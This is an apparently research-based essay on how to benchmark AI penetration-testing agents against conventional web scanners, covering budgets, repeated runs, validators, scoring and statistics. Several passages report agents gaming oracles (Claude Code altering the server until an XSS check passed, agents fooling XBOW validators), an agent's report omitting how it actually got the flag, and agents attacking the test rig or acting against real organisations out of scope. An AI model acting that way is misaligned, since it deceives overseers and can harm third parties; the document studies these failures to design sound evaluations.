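Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. A token limit constrains only the agent, because SQLMap doesn't use tokens. A low limit can greatly understate what an agent can do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Newer models gained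 more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit also understates the gap between them. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

The runs on XBOW were much smaller. Codex with GPT-5 used 183.7 million tokens over 208 runs, or about 0.9 million each, under a limit of 75 cents. Some of its failed runs might have succeeded with a higher limit, though many runs ended before reaching it.

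A short time limit usually puts the scanner at a disadvantage. Olsson and colleagues gave each scanner eight hours per application, while the median Codex run on XBOW took 165 seconds with GPT-5 and 54 seconds with GPT-5.5. A ten-minute limit would not have affected most of those agent runs, but it could have stopped SQLMap during its delay-based tests. But agents aren't always faster. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that models running on local machines took longer than Bandit, a rule-based program that checks source code.

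Extra time doesn't help every agent either. In Erdem's study, the small model qwen2.5-coder marked the attack complete too early in 52 of its 100 runs, while GPT-4o-mini reached its 25-step limit in 23 runs. A higher limit could have helped in some of GPT-4o-mini's failed runs, but not in those that qwen2.5-coder ended itself.

A limit on requests hurts scanners most, because they work by trying many inputs. Invicti, which sells a scanner, says its product can send a large number of requests within minutes. On a mailing list for ZAP users, Demetri (2016), in *Active Scan gives different results*, counted 203 requests for one kind of test on a single login page in one scan, and 329 in another. A limit of 500 requests per application would end a scan like that within a few pages, while an agent that tries a handful of well-chosen inputs might never reach it. The limit makes sense if the question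 is about a fragile live site, or one whose firewall blocks clients that send many requests, but on a disposable copy it only penalizes the scanner's method.

It is probably best to set generous limits on time and money and record when each finding arrived. Researchers can then report how many flaws each side had confirmed after ten minutes, one hour and eight hours without rerunning the tests. Dhakal and colleagues did this with spending. GPT-5.5 had a limit of $5 per target but solved 89 of the 104 targets for 75 cents or less each. The method isn't exact, because an agent that knows it has less money may work differently.

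To compare costs, AISI recommends cost per success, a measure from its partner Irregular, a security company. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Codex with GPT-5 cost $27.71 for a pass over XBOW and solved 70 targets, or 40 cents per success. OpenCode, a competing assistant with the same model, solved about 55 per pass at 21 cents each. Failures account for most of Codex's bill, at 51 cents each compared with 15 cents for a solved target. As the budget rises, the cost per success first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra money goes to attempts that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for a company deciding what to buy, but finding out what an agent can do at all requires a higher limit.

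### Chance and repeated runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Lowering the temperature doesn't make an agent repeatable. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), if a run contains L random decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, the probability that two runs agree on every decision is at most κ^L. With 100 decisions and κ = 0.95, that is 0.6%. If a lower temperature raises κ to 0.97, the bound is still 4.8%. Handing half of the decisions to fixed rules, with κ still at 0.95, would raise it to 7.7%. Two runs can take different paths and still find the same flaw, so the bound applies to the path and not directly to the findings.

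Erdem measured how much results vary by having four models each attack the same server 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all of the server's three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder in 25. The instructions listed the attack phases in order and named the tools, including SQLMap. The SQL injection counted as found when SQLMap reported it. The variation therefore came mostly from how the models used the tools. A fixed script that ran the same tools in the same order would probably have succeeded almost every time, but Erdem didn't include one. These are small or older models, and stronger ones may be more consistent on such an easy target.

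Researchers often account for chance by reporting pass@k, the share of targets an agent solves at least once in k attempts. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) counts 11 benchmarks that use pass@k or a plain pass-or-fail score. If an agent has a probability p of solving a target on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its probability of solving the target at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that solves a target 30% of the time therefore has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. This is how the Illinois group's first agent could succeed in under half of its single attempts and still score 73.3% at pass@5.

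The July 2026 study of plain coding agents on XBOW shows the same effect. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 targets in each of two passes. It solved 59 targets both times and 22 only once, for a total of 81. If all targets had been equally hard, each with a 67.3% chance of being solved, two passes should have solved about 93. The total was lower because Codex nearly always solves some targets and nearly always fails on others. A third pass would therefore probably add fewer targets than the second, which added 11 for another $27.71, or $2.52 each.

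Repeating a scanner run is less useful. ZAP's developers say that results can differ slightly between scans, usually because the spiders are sensitive to small changes such as network speed. If ZAP finds exactly the same URLs on an unchanged target, they expect the same alerts. They don't publish measurements, but the claim fits how the tool works.

Scanners that use a language model behave more like agents, with results that vary between runs. YuraScanner, which uses a model to plan its tasks, found 24 XSS flaws in the shop program osCommerce in one run and 11 in another, with 8 in common. SpiderSapien found 19 and then 17, with 12 in common. A single run of each could therefore have put either scanner ahead.

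Comparing an agent's pass@5 with one scan gives the agent five chances and the scanner one. Repeating the same scan five times would match the agent's running time but would mostly produce the same findings. The scanner should get five different configurations, with the same total budget as the agent. For ZAP, these could be the traditional spider, the browser-driven spider, a second user account with different permissions, the application's API description, and a stronger attack setting. Researchers should choose the configurations before seeing results and count the false alarms from all five. The SQL injection protocol runs each tool configuration three times, which is enough to check whether results are stable. It would need more configurations if it also reported pass@5 for the agents.

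Reports should also give the average result of single attempts, because many site owners will run an agent only once. An owner who runs it five times pays for all five runs and has to check the findings from each, because they don't know in advance which run succeeded.

### Separating the model, the harness and the tools

Dhakal and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time, so their results help show which parts matter. Each row below covers two passes over the 104 targets, but the cost is for one pass.

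| Agent and model | First pass | Second pass | Either pass | Both passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | 54 | $32.81 |
| Codex, GPT-5, whole-system security prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | 53 | $32.28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 | 74 | $50.49 |
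| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 93 | $69.53 |

The model made the largest difference. With the harness unchanged, the average share of targets solved per pass rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit per target also rose, from 75 cents to $1.50 and then $5, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 targets for 75 cents or less each, so the higher limit explains little of the gain. GPT-5.5 also used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

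The choice of general-purpose harness mattered too. Codex solved at least 12 more targets per pass than OpenCode and Pi with the same model. Part of this gap may arise because OpenAI makes both Codex and the GPT models, and Dhakal and colleagues tested no other company's models. OpenCode and Pi also gave up earlier on many failed targets, which made them cheaper but left them fewer chances to recover from a dead end.

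Codex solved fewer targets on average, and cost more, with either of two sets of security instructions added to its prompt than with the default prompt. Two prompts on one model can't prove that such instructions never work, but they do show that a longer, more expert prompt isn't necessarily better. Testers can use the practice applications to check whether a prompt helps.

The effect of specialized harnesses is harder to judge. MAPTA divides the work among a coordinator, agents that run code in a sandbox, and a validator that demands a working exploit. Its developers reported 76.9% on XBOW with GPT-5, 9.6 percentage points above plain Codex's average, at a lower cost per target. PentestGPT V2 adds a memory and a search over possible attack paths, and its developers reported 85.0% with GPT-5.2, 5.2 points above plain Codex's average. With the same models, two passes of plain Codex together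 solved 77.9% and 88.5%, slightly more than either system. This is weak evidence against specialized harnesses, because Codex had two attempts and, in MAPTA's case, cost more than twice as much.

Both leads are also uncertain. Dhakal and colleagues didn't run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves, and their repaired copy of XBOW may differ from the one those systems were tested on. Pi's two passes differed by 12 targets, which is more than either lead. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of general web agents, found that with the same number of steps, a plain agent could beat a more elaborate one in one run and lose to it in the next. A fair test would run the specialized and plain agents several times each on identical targets.

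The study doesn't isolate the tools' effect, since it had no arm that barred SQLMap and none that ran SQLMap alone. On the six targets with SQL injection, Codex succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts with GPT-5 and in 11 of 12 with each of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Without the private command logs, readers can't tell how much of that success came from SQLMap.

### What the failed runs contain

For an audit he presented for ProjectDiscovery in August 2026, Koyalwar ran Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models on the 54 usable Argus targets. He then read all the failed runs that qualified for the audit, which coincidentally also numbered 54. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the exploit. Only one failed because the agent never found the flaw.

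Agents often fail for mundane reasons. One worked out the whole attack chain but failed because it hadn't encoded an ampersand in a form. Another read the correct machine name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests to the wrong machine. A third named the CVE and the technique three times over forty turns but tried something else each time.

This matters for a comparison with conventional tools because flag scoring gives none of the 46 runs any credit, although most might earn some for recognizing the flaw. Some of the agents might also have succeeded if they had handed the last step to a program that, like SQLMap, always encodes ampersands correctly. Running the agents with such tools would test that. The finding may not apply to large sites, because each Argus target is a small application built around a flaw, which makes the flaw easier to find than on a shop with hundreds of pages.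 Koyalwar judged the runs alone, and his two methods for separating missing ability from an unlucky run gave results that differed by a factor of about five.

He regards the solve rates as a minimum, since a better setup might raise them. But his audit suggests they may also be too high. In the subset of runs he checked for this, about a quarter got the flag by a route other than the intended one. In one run, the SQL injection was already working when the agent found an exposed password and used that to get the flag instead. Its final report described a normal success and left out the password. Replaying the injection would still have correctly confirmed the flaw.

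In the audit, the open-weight models together solved 52 targets and the Anthropic models 48, but the best single open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved 45. Combining four models' results raises the total much as repeated runs do, and Koyalwar says the four-target gap is too small for his method to measure. He also found that the cost of running the models varied about a hundredfold, so an equal spending limit can allow very different amounts of work.

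### Keeping agents inside the test

Some of Koyalwar's agents treated the test rig as part of the target. He saw this most often on targets with no working solution, and in every case the agent had first concluded that the rig belonged to the challenge. The rig looked to the agents like another service on the network, and nobody had told them it was out of bounds.

Any study that uses repaired copies to measure false alarms has to guard against the agent attacking the test rig, which it might do because the flaw it is looking for has been fixed. The prompt should list the addresses the agent may test, forbid everything else, and say that reporting no flaw is an acceptable result. The rig also has to be inaccessible to the agent, because the agent may not follow the prompt.

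In 2026 the same kind of behavior affected real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in a July evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model developers' misuse filters. It found no evidence of resulting harm. Errors in some task prompts led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents from their own tests.

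AISI now intends to require its researchers to justify internet access for each evaluation, and to add monitoring that can block an action during a run. General security monitoring caught the July incident only after agents had been acting out of scope for days. A comparison of web testing tools is easier to contain because it doesn't require internet access. Researchers can install every tool in advance, keep the target and the agent on a closed network, and stop any run that tries to connect elsewhere. They should apply the same network rules to the scanners, which can follow a link to somebody else's site if the tester sets the scope too widely.

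## Scoring reports, false alarms and duplicates

The tools report their findings in different forms. The agent may write a page about the shop's search box, Burp Scanner may list issues with severity grades, and SQLMap may print a few lines naming an injectable parameter. Before counting successes, the researchers have to split these reports into single claims, decide which are true, and match the true ones to entries in the ground truth. A careless choice at any of these steps can favor one side as much as an unfair time limit can.

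### Precision and recall

A report that matches a known flaw is a true positive, or hit. A report of something that isn't a flaw is a false positive, or false alarm. A known flaw that the tool didn't report is a false negative. Recall is the share of known flaws that the tool found, and precision is the share of its claims that were right:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

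precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. The invented shop has 118 parameters and one known flaw, so a tool that reported SQL injection on every parameter would have perfect recall but a precision below 1%. Scores that combine the two, such as F3, depend on the weight given to each.

False alarms add up over an application's safe parameters, so even an accurate test has poor precision when flaws are rare. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive on a 99% accurate test has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. He concluded that asking a language model whether a flaw is real produces far too many false alarms.

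### Unpacking grouped alerts

Burp's reports have three levels. An issue is a type of flaw, an alert covers one address, and an instance is a single request with its reply. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) scanned the teaching applications DVWA and WebGoat with Burp Suite Professional and found that 91 detections had been grouped into about 30 alerts.

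Suppose one alert covers three parameters on a page, two of them vulnerable and one safe. If the scorer counts the alert as one hit, it misses a flaw and a false alarm. If it counts the alert as one false alarm, it misses both flaws. Scoring each parameter separately correctly gives two hits and one false alarm. However, if Burp sends five payloads to the same parameter and all five work, the report lists five instances of one flaw, so the scorer should merge instances that share a page, request type and parameter.

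Sun and colleagues tested how much grouping matters when a language model filters the scanner's output. They resent each recorded request, gave the reply to the model, and had it label the detection true or false. When the model judged whole alerts, the best setting removed 42.9% of Burp's false alarms and kept 51.7% of the real flaws in the test set. When it judged single cases with a better prompt, it removed 47.6% and kept 62.1%.

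These percentages are consistent with 21 false alarms among the 91 detections. If that is right, judging single cases removed 10 false alarms instead of 9 and kept 54 real cases instead of 45. The filter would still have discarded 16 of Burp's 70 real detections. The study supports splitting alerts into single cases but gives little support for letting a model delete them.

Some alerts don't belong in the count. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes ZAP's false alarms on DVWA mainly to alerts about the application's framework. Counting only reports of the same class of flaw as the ground truth excludes these alerts, along with an agent's general remarks about weak security settings.

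### Five oracles

An oracle then has to check whether each claim is true. The five common kinds of oracle differ in which claims they wrongly accept or reject, and in whether they work for scanners.

| Oracle | Can accept a false claim when | Can reject a real flaw when | Works for a scanner's alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flag | The agent reaches the flag by another route | The agent proves the flaw but never reaches the flag | Rarely, though SQLMap can copy out a flag from a database |
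| Patched against vulnerable copy | The two copies differ in something besides the flaw | The patch is incomplete, so the test works on both | Yes, after a script turns the alert into a runnable test |
| Replayed evidence | The agent fakes the effect that the replay looks for | The evidence lacks a step or a valid login | Yes, if the alert includes its request |
| Expert review | The expert trusts a convincing description | The expert can't reproduce the effect in the time available | Yes |
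| LLM judge | The description is vague or persuasive | The description is unusual | Yes, but the judge reads text and doesn't test the target |

The SQL injection protocol's oracle, a replay on both copies, works best for comparing agents with scanners. Experts should judge the cases the replay can't settle. With this oracle, scores don't depend on how persuasively the agent writes or whether the scanner steals data.

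When tools are compared on the same flaws, a working exploit may not show that a tool exploited the intended one. In Koyalwar's audit of the Argus runs, half of the solves had left the intended path. The common view, as stated in *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive work, is that "a working exploit is proof on its own." Automatic checks of the target can also be wrong. According to *CyberEvolver*, the original CVE-Bench confirmed one kind of SQL injection by looking for a delay command in the database's log. That command can appear in the log even if the database treated it as harmless text.

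*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for catching such errors. The team applied it to CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped to build, and removed 33 percentage points of overstated success. Version 2.0 includes the corrections, and version 2.1.0 requires an agent to run code on the server, whereas earlier versions accepted an uploaded file. A CVE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

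Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the tasks on a customer-service benchmark, because some tasks were impossible and doing nothing counted as correct. Security tests with repaired copies have a similar weakness. If half of the test cases have no flaw, a tool that never reports anything is right half the time, so overall accuracy is a poor main measure. Before a study starts, its designers can check the scoring by submitting an empty report and a report that claims every flaw on every page. The first should score zero recall, and the second should score very low precision.

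### Evidence that a program replays

To reduce false alarms, XBOW has its agent submit evidence that a program without a language model then checks. Dolan-Gavitt, who works at XBOW, calls such programs validators. For SQL injection, the agent submits two requests that should make the database wait one and five seconds, respectively, and the validator sends both and times the replies. For XSS, the agent submits a URL, and the validator opens it in a browser and checks that a script ran on the expected site. For flaws that expose files or internal data, XBOW plants a random string beforehand and checks whether the agent can produce it.

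An agent's own test isn't enough to confirm a vulnerability. In one example, a quoting mistake made the agent read the password file on its own machine, and it took the contents as proof that it had broken into the target.

For a flaw that lets visitors read files on the server, a lenient validator accepts a request that returns one well-known system file, which produces more false alarms. A strict validator requires a script that returns any file the validator specifies, so it misses real flaws that expose only some files. A comparison has to use the same validator for agents and scanners, because a strict one would probably lower the scanners' scores more than the agents'. An agent can usually rewrite its evidence to fit the required form, for example by encoding a request differently. A scanner produces evidence in a fixed form, so the researchers have to write a small converter that,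 for example, turns Burp's recorded request into the two timed requests.

Agents also found ways around XBOW's validators. One version of the XSS validator didn't check the type of URL, so an agent submitted one that was itself a script and ran without involving the target. Another version had a browser protection switched off, which let an agent disguise where its page came from. A third accepted a message in the browser's console as proof of XSS.

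Dolan-Gavitt reports that the company used validators to attack thousands of applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and reported 174 flaws, 22 of which had CVE IDs at the time of the talk. Although he promises zero false positives in the talk's title, he says in his slides that validators that need no planted data give somewhat more false alarms, and that some products, such as home file servers, intentionally let users read any file. Agents are most likely to beat scanners on access-control and business logic flaws, which are also hard to validate automatically.

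### An agent that games the oracle

*RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, July 2026) measured how badly a replay can fail when the agent can tamper with the replay's inputs. The researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the source code of real web applications and a command line on the test server, and asked it to find XSS. They tried five oracles on the same 27 applications, each with one more safeguard than the last, and checked by hand which accepted reports were real.

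| Oracle | Accepted reports | Real flaws | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A browser must run the script | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The same, on a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| The same, with limits on what the submitted proof can do | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| The same, with separate attacker and victim accounts | 14 | 14 | 100% |

When the agent judged its own findings, it often saw its text come back in a page and assumed that a browser would run it. The browser check stopped that mistake, but precision collapsed because the agent often used the server's command line to change the database or files until the check passed. A fresh copy of the application removes anything planted that way. The attacker's half of the proof can only send web requests, and the victim's half can only do ordinary things like clicking and filling in a field.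 With separate accounts, an administrator who adds a script to a page where administrators may put scripts no longer counts as an attack.

The agent also found more real flaws with the better oracles, 14 instead of 5. When it judged its own results, it often mistook a failure for a success and stopped early. A rejection from RECEIPT made it keep looking. This raises a fairness problem for comparisons with scanners, which can't learn from a rejection. An oracle that answers during the run gives the agent many chances to correct itself, with feedback the researchers pay for. It is simpler to withhold the oracle's verdicts until the run ends. A product that includes its own validator can still use it during the run, as long as the validator's running cost counts against the budget.

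On a larger set of 50 current applications, with a limit of $20 per application, RECEIPT accepted 30 reports. All 30 were real, and 24 were new. By the same formula as for the harmless parameters, the true share of false reports could still be as high as 9.5%. The same agent without RECEIPT reported 27 flaws, of which 10 were real.

Lyu and colleagues had to repair six of those ten by hand before they worked in a browser, so a strict automatic replay would have accepted only four. They gave the scanners similar help. ZAP had raised 22 alerts about possible XSS and YuraScanner had raised 10, and the researchers replayed each one in a browser with input that would run if the flaw were real. None of the inputs ran. Any study should decide before it starts how much repair a report may receive, then apply the same rule to an agent's write-up and a scanner's alert.

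A black-box agent has no command line on the target, so it can't plant scripts in the database as this one did, but the other safeguards still matter. Someone also has to decide which accounts count as attackers, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong decision could let false claims through.

### Targets that mislead the agent

A replay protects the score from the agent's mistakes, but it can't recover a flaw that the agent gave up on. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to misleading replies from the target. It ran five models in the same harness against Juice Shop, in 225 pairs of runs. One run in each pair was normal, and in the other a proxy changed certain replies after the shop had processed the request, so the flaw still worked but the agent saw a misleading reply.

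A run counted as a success only if the log contained proof of the flaw, the final report listed the flaw, and the rest of the log supported that finding.

| Flaw | What the proxy changed | Success, normal | Success, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in login or search | Successful attacks looked like failed logins or empty searches, every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| A login token containing a password hash | The hash was missing from the first token only | 84.0% | 58.7% |
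| Access to another customer's basket | The first two views showed the agent's own empty basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |

The agents usually recovered when the proof became available again later. For SQL injection, the usual requests never produced it again, and the agents mostly repeated themselves, taking a median of 14 more actions without finding another way to prove the flaw. A differently encoded request would have worked because the proxy didn't recognize it. The agents tried another approach in 19 of the 75 misleading runs, but none worked. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs didn't help.

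Chen and colleagues didn't test a scanner. A scanner that looks for database errors or differences between pages reads the same replies as the agent, so a target that sends false replies would probably defeat it too. But SQLMap's long list of encodings might include one that the proxy missed. Testing this would be useful and take little effort.

The replay has to reach the target directly. If it goes through the same proxy or firewall as the agent, it may get the same false reply and reject a real flaw. The three-part test of success is also worth copying, because a model that has read about Juice Shop's flaws could report the right one without proving it, and the log would show this. A correct report with no supporting evidence should get credit for suspicion at most.

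### Claims that nobody could confirm

A failed replay doesn't prove that the claim was false. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an agent system that tries to confirm reported flaws by exploiting them. For each of CVE-Bench's 40 flaws, they gave it the flaw's type, its location in the code and the code itself. Using GPT-4o, an older model, the system exploited 12 of the 40 in at least one of five runs. All 40 were real, so a scorer who treated each failure as a refutation would have wrongly labeled 28 of them false alarms.

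The written report can also be wrong even when the exploit worked. Sajadi and colleagues followed the system's instructions in a fresh environment, and 11 of the 12 exploits worked. The other had succeeded in the system's own run, but its report included steps that didn't belong.

A study should sort claims into confirmed, refuted and unresolved. A claim is refuted if, for example, the reported effect also appears on the repaired copy or an expert shows that the code handles the input safely. Experts should review the unresolved claims without knowing which tool they came from. If some remain unresolved, the study can give precision as a range, counting them all as false for the low end and all as true for the high end.

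### Matching reports to known flaws

Confirmed claims still need pairing with entries in the ground truth. The most complete procedure is the one by Conde and colleagues, released under the name EthiBench in May 2026. It has four steps:

1. Security researchers write an entry for each known flaw, with its name, category and description and any additional information.
2. A language model compares every report with every entry and marks each pair that could be the same flaw. It may mark several entries for one report, because a vague report can fit more than one.
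3. A program chooses the largest set of marked pairs in which no report and no entry appears twice. The chosen pairs are the true positives. A report with marks that the program didn't choose is a duplicate, and a report with no marks is unmatched.
4. From time to time, experts review the unmatched reports. If one describes a real flaw, they add it to the ground truth, and the program scores everything again.

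The third step is a maximum bipartite matching, meaning the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. Conde and colleagues compute it with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for this problem. Suppose report A could describe flaw 1 or flaw 2, and report B only flaw 1. A program that went down the list and matched A to flaw 1 would leave B unmatched and count one hit. The Hungarian algorithm matches A to flaw 2 and B to flaw 1, and counts two hits.

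Duplicates don't count toward precision or recall. This is sensible because a second report of a real flaw isn't wrong. But each duplicate takes time to read, so studies should also publish the number of duplicates.

Because the program always finds the largest pairing of reports with flaws, it counts ambiguous reports in the tool's favor. If reports A and B both describe flaw 1, but A is so vague that it also fits flaw 2, the tool gets credit for a flaw it never found. Requiring a page, a request type and a parameter in each report would prevent most of these errors for injection flaws. A scanner's alerts usually contain all three, and an ordinary program could then compare them without a language model. The model is still useful for business logic flaws, which people describe in very different ways.

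The model compares texts, so a guess that happens to describe a listed flaw counts as a hit even if the tool tested nothing. A study that scores whether tools confirmed their findings needs the replay as well.

Conde and colleagues checked GPT 5.4 Mini against 50 reports that security researchers had already sorted, 25 of them real and 25 false. It misjudged about one of the 50 on average, calling a real finding a duplicate. Chen and colleagues had two language models independently judge whether the logs supported each of 450 reports. The two models agreed on 416, a third model settled the rest, and a human expert then checked all 450. Both checks used reports by agents. Scanner alerts look quite different, so researchers should repeat the check on a sample of them before relying on a model to match both kinds of report.

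### What the protocol found

Conde and colleagues tried the protocol on three agent systems, Strix, PentAGI and Claude Code, with up to four models each and three runs per setup. The three targets had 108 known flaws: 60 in a practice bank, 28 in a practice payment application and 20 in one XBOW target, which would have earned a single point under XBOW's own scoring.

No setup found every flaw in one run. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, with a precision of 81.2%. With the same model, Strix was about 14 points more precise than Claude Code, but its recall was about 19 points lower. PentAGI, also with that model, found nearly as many flaws as Claude Code, but its precision was about 11.5 points lower. Each setup was run only three times, so gaps smaller than these could easily be due to chance. Flag scoring can't show these differences, which could affect the choice of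 tool. Strix might suit somebody with an hour a week to read reports, while Claude Code might be better before a product launch.

Combining the three runs raised recall for every system, but sometimes added too many false alarms. Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall and stayed comparatively precise. PentAGI with Sonnet accumulated so many false alarms that on two of the targets its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, fell below its single-run average. Pass@k would not have shown this, because it measures only what the repeated attempts find and leaves out false alarms.

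None of the three systems is a conventional tool, so the experiments don't show how well the protocol handles scanners. PentAGI wrote one long report instead of a list of findings, so the researchers had one language model split it into separate findings and a second check each against the original. Converting a scanner's output should be easier because it is already in a regular format.

### Rescoring both sides

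Expert review can add flaws to the ground truth, which changes the score of every tool in the study. Suppose a target has 10 known flaws and a scanner finds 5 of them. An agent files 9 reports. Six match known flaws, but two of those describe the same flaw, so the agent has 5 hits, 1 duplicate and 3 unmatched reports, and appears to tie with the scanner. Experts then review the unmatched reports and confirm that one describes a real flaw missing from the list, which the scanner didn't report. The target now has 11 known flaws, of which the agent found 6 and the scanner found 5.

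| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 10 | 11 |
| Agent's hits, duplicates and unmatched reports | 5, 1 and 3 | 6, 1 and 2 |
| Agent's recall | 5/10 = 50% | 6/11 = 54.5% |
| Agent's precision | 5/8 = 62.5% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Scanner's recall | 5/10 = 50% | 5/11 = 45.5% |

The researchers have to rescore both the agent and the scanner. If they updated only the agent's score, they would compare its 54.5% with the scanner's old 50% and report about half of the real gap. Rescoring can also help the scanner. If one of its alerts had pointed to the new flaw, the first count would have treated that alert as a false alarm, but the second would count it as a hit, and the two tools would tie at 6/11. The researchers therefore need to keep every raw report from every run and match them all again whenever the list of flaws changes.

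The experts also have to review both sides' unmatched reports with the same care. Suppose the scanner has 60 unmatched alerts and the agent has three. If the experts check only the three and dismiss the 60 as noise, only the agent can add flaws to the list, and every flaw it adds lowers the scanner's recall. If there are too many alerts to check, the experts can review a random sample and estimate how many real flaws the rest contain.

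Some flaws will remain that neither tool reported, so both recall figures are probably too high. Counting those flaws would lower both figures by the same proportion. In the example, the agent would still have found six flaws for every five the scanner found.

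## Deciding whether the agent is better

In the rescoring example, the agent ended with 6 of 11 flaws and the scanner with 5. A one-flaw lead could easily be luck, and it doesn't account for the time someone spent reading each side's reports. Before calling either side better, researchers have to choose a measure and work out how much of the gap chance could explain.

### What "better" can mean

An agent can be better than the conventional tools by finding more flaws, finding flaws that nothing else finds, raising fewer false alarms, costing less per validated finding, or taking less of people's time. In a study that measures all five, different tools will often win on different measures. In the trial by Conde and colleagues, Claude Code had the highest F1 score and was the cheapest and fastest, Strix raised the fewest false alarms, and PentAGI scored highest for severity.

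The severity score is based on each flaw's rating on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Conde and colleagues give 3 points for a flaw rated below 4, 15 for one below 7, 30 for one below 9 and 50 for anything higher, so one critical flaw outweighs sixteen minor ones. They say other weightings would do as well. Some record of severity is better than none. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* did not record severity, and concedes that most of its agent's detections may have been minor or doubtful.

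The measure that matters depends on who is choosing. For example, a testing firm that already runs SQLMap and Burp Scanner on every job cares mostly about what an agent would add.

### Weighing precision against recall

Studies often combine precision and recall in a single F-beta score:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much recall counts. F1 weights the two equally, F0.5 favors precision, and F3 puts 90% of the weight on recall. The choice can reverse a result:

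| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Tool B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

On a site with 100 flaws, A finds 50 and raises about 6 false alarms, while B finds 80 and raises 120. B therefore raises nearly four more false alarms for each extra flaw it finds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed flaw would be. B has the higher F_β score only when β is above about 1.4, and few people could say whether their own β is above or below that.

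The choice of β also affected the ranking in the trial by Conde and colleagues. With the same model, PentAGI beat Strix by 12.4 points on F1 but trailed it by 0.3 on F0.5. They also suggest comparing recall only among systems that reach a minimum precision, such as 95%. A minimum is probably easier to defend than a value of β, because a buyer can understand a rule that at most one reported finding in twenty may be a false alarm. Researchers should set the minimum or β before they see any scores.

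### Comparing the two sides flaw by flaw

Suppose a study has 100 known vulnerabilities. The agent finds 62 and the conventional tools find 50, with 42 found by both.

| | Tools find it | Tools miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finds it | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| Agent misses it | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The comparison depends on the 28 flaws that one side found and the other missed, called discordant pairs. The 42 that both found and the 30 that both missed don't favor either side. If the two sides were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either one, like a fair coin toss. Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. In its exact form, the p-value is the probability that 28 fair tosses split 20 to 8 or more unevenly in either direction. This is about 0.036, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

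An unpaired test treats the 62 and the 50 as results from two separate sets of 100 flaws and gives a p-value of about 0.09. It ignores that the agent and the tool were tested on the same flaws, some easy for both and some hard for both.

The totals alone don't determine the test's result. If the agent had found all 50 of the tools' flaws and 12 more, the discordant pairs would split 12 to 0 and the p-value would be 0.0005. If the two sides had shared only 12 finds, the split would be 50 to 38 and the p-value about 0.24. The totals are 62 and 50 in every case, so a paper has to publish the result for each flaw before anyone else can run the test.

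The exact test is conservative, so it misses more real differences than necessary. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios where the two sides were equally good. At the 5% level, a test should find a false difference in at most 5% of such cases. The exact version found one in 2.0% on average. The paper advises against it and recommends, among others, the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the example, it gives 0.024 instead of 0.036. Both are below 0.05, but the two versions could disagree in a closer case, so researchers should pick one in advance.

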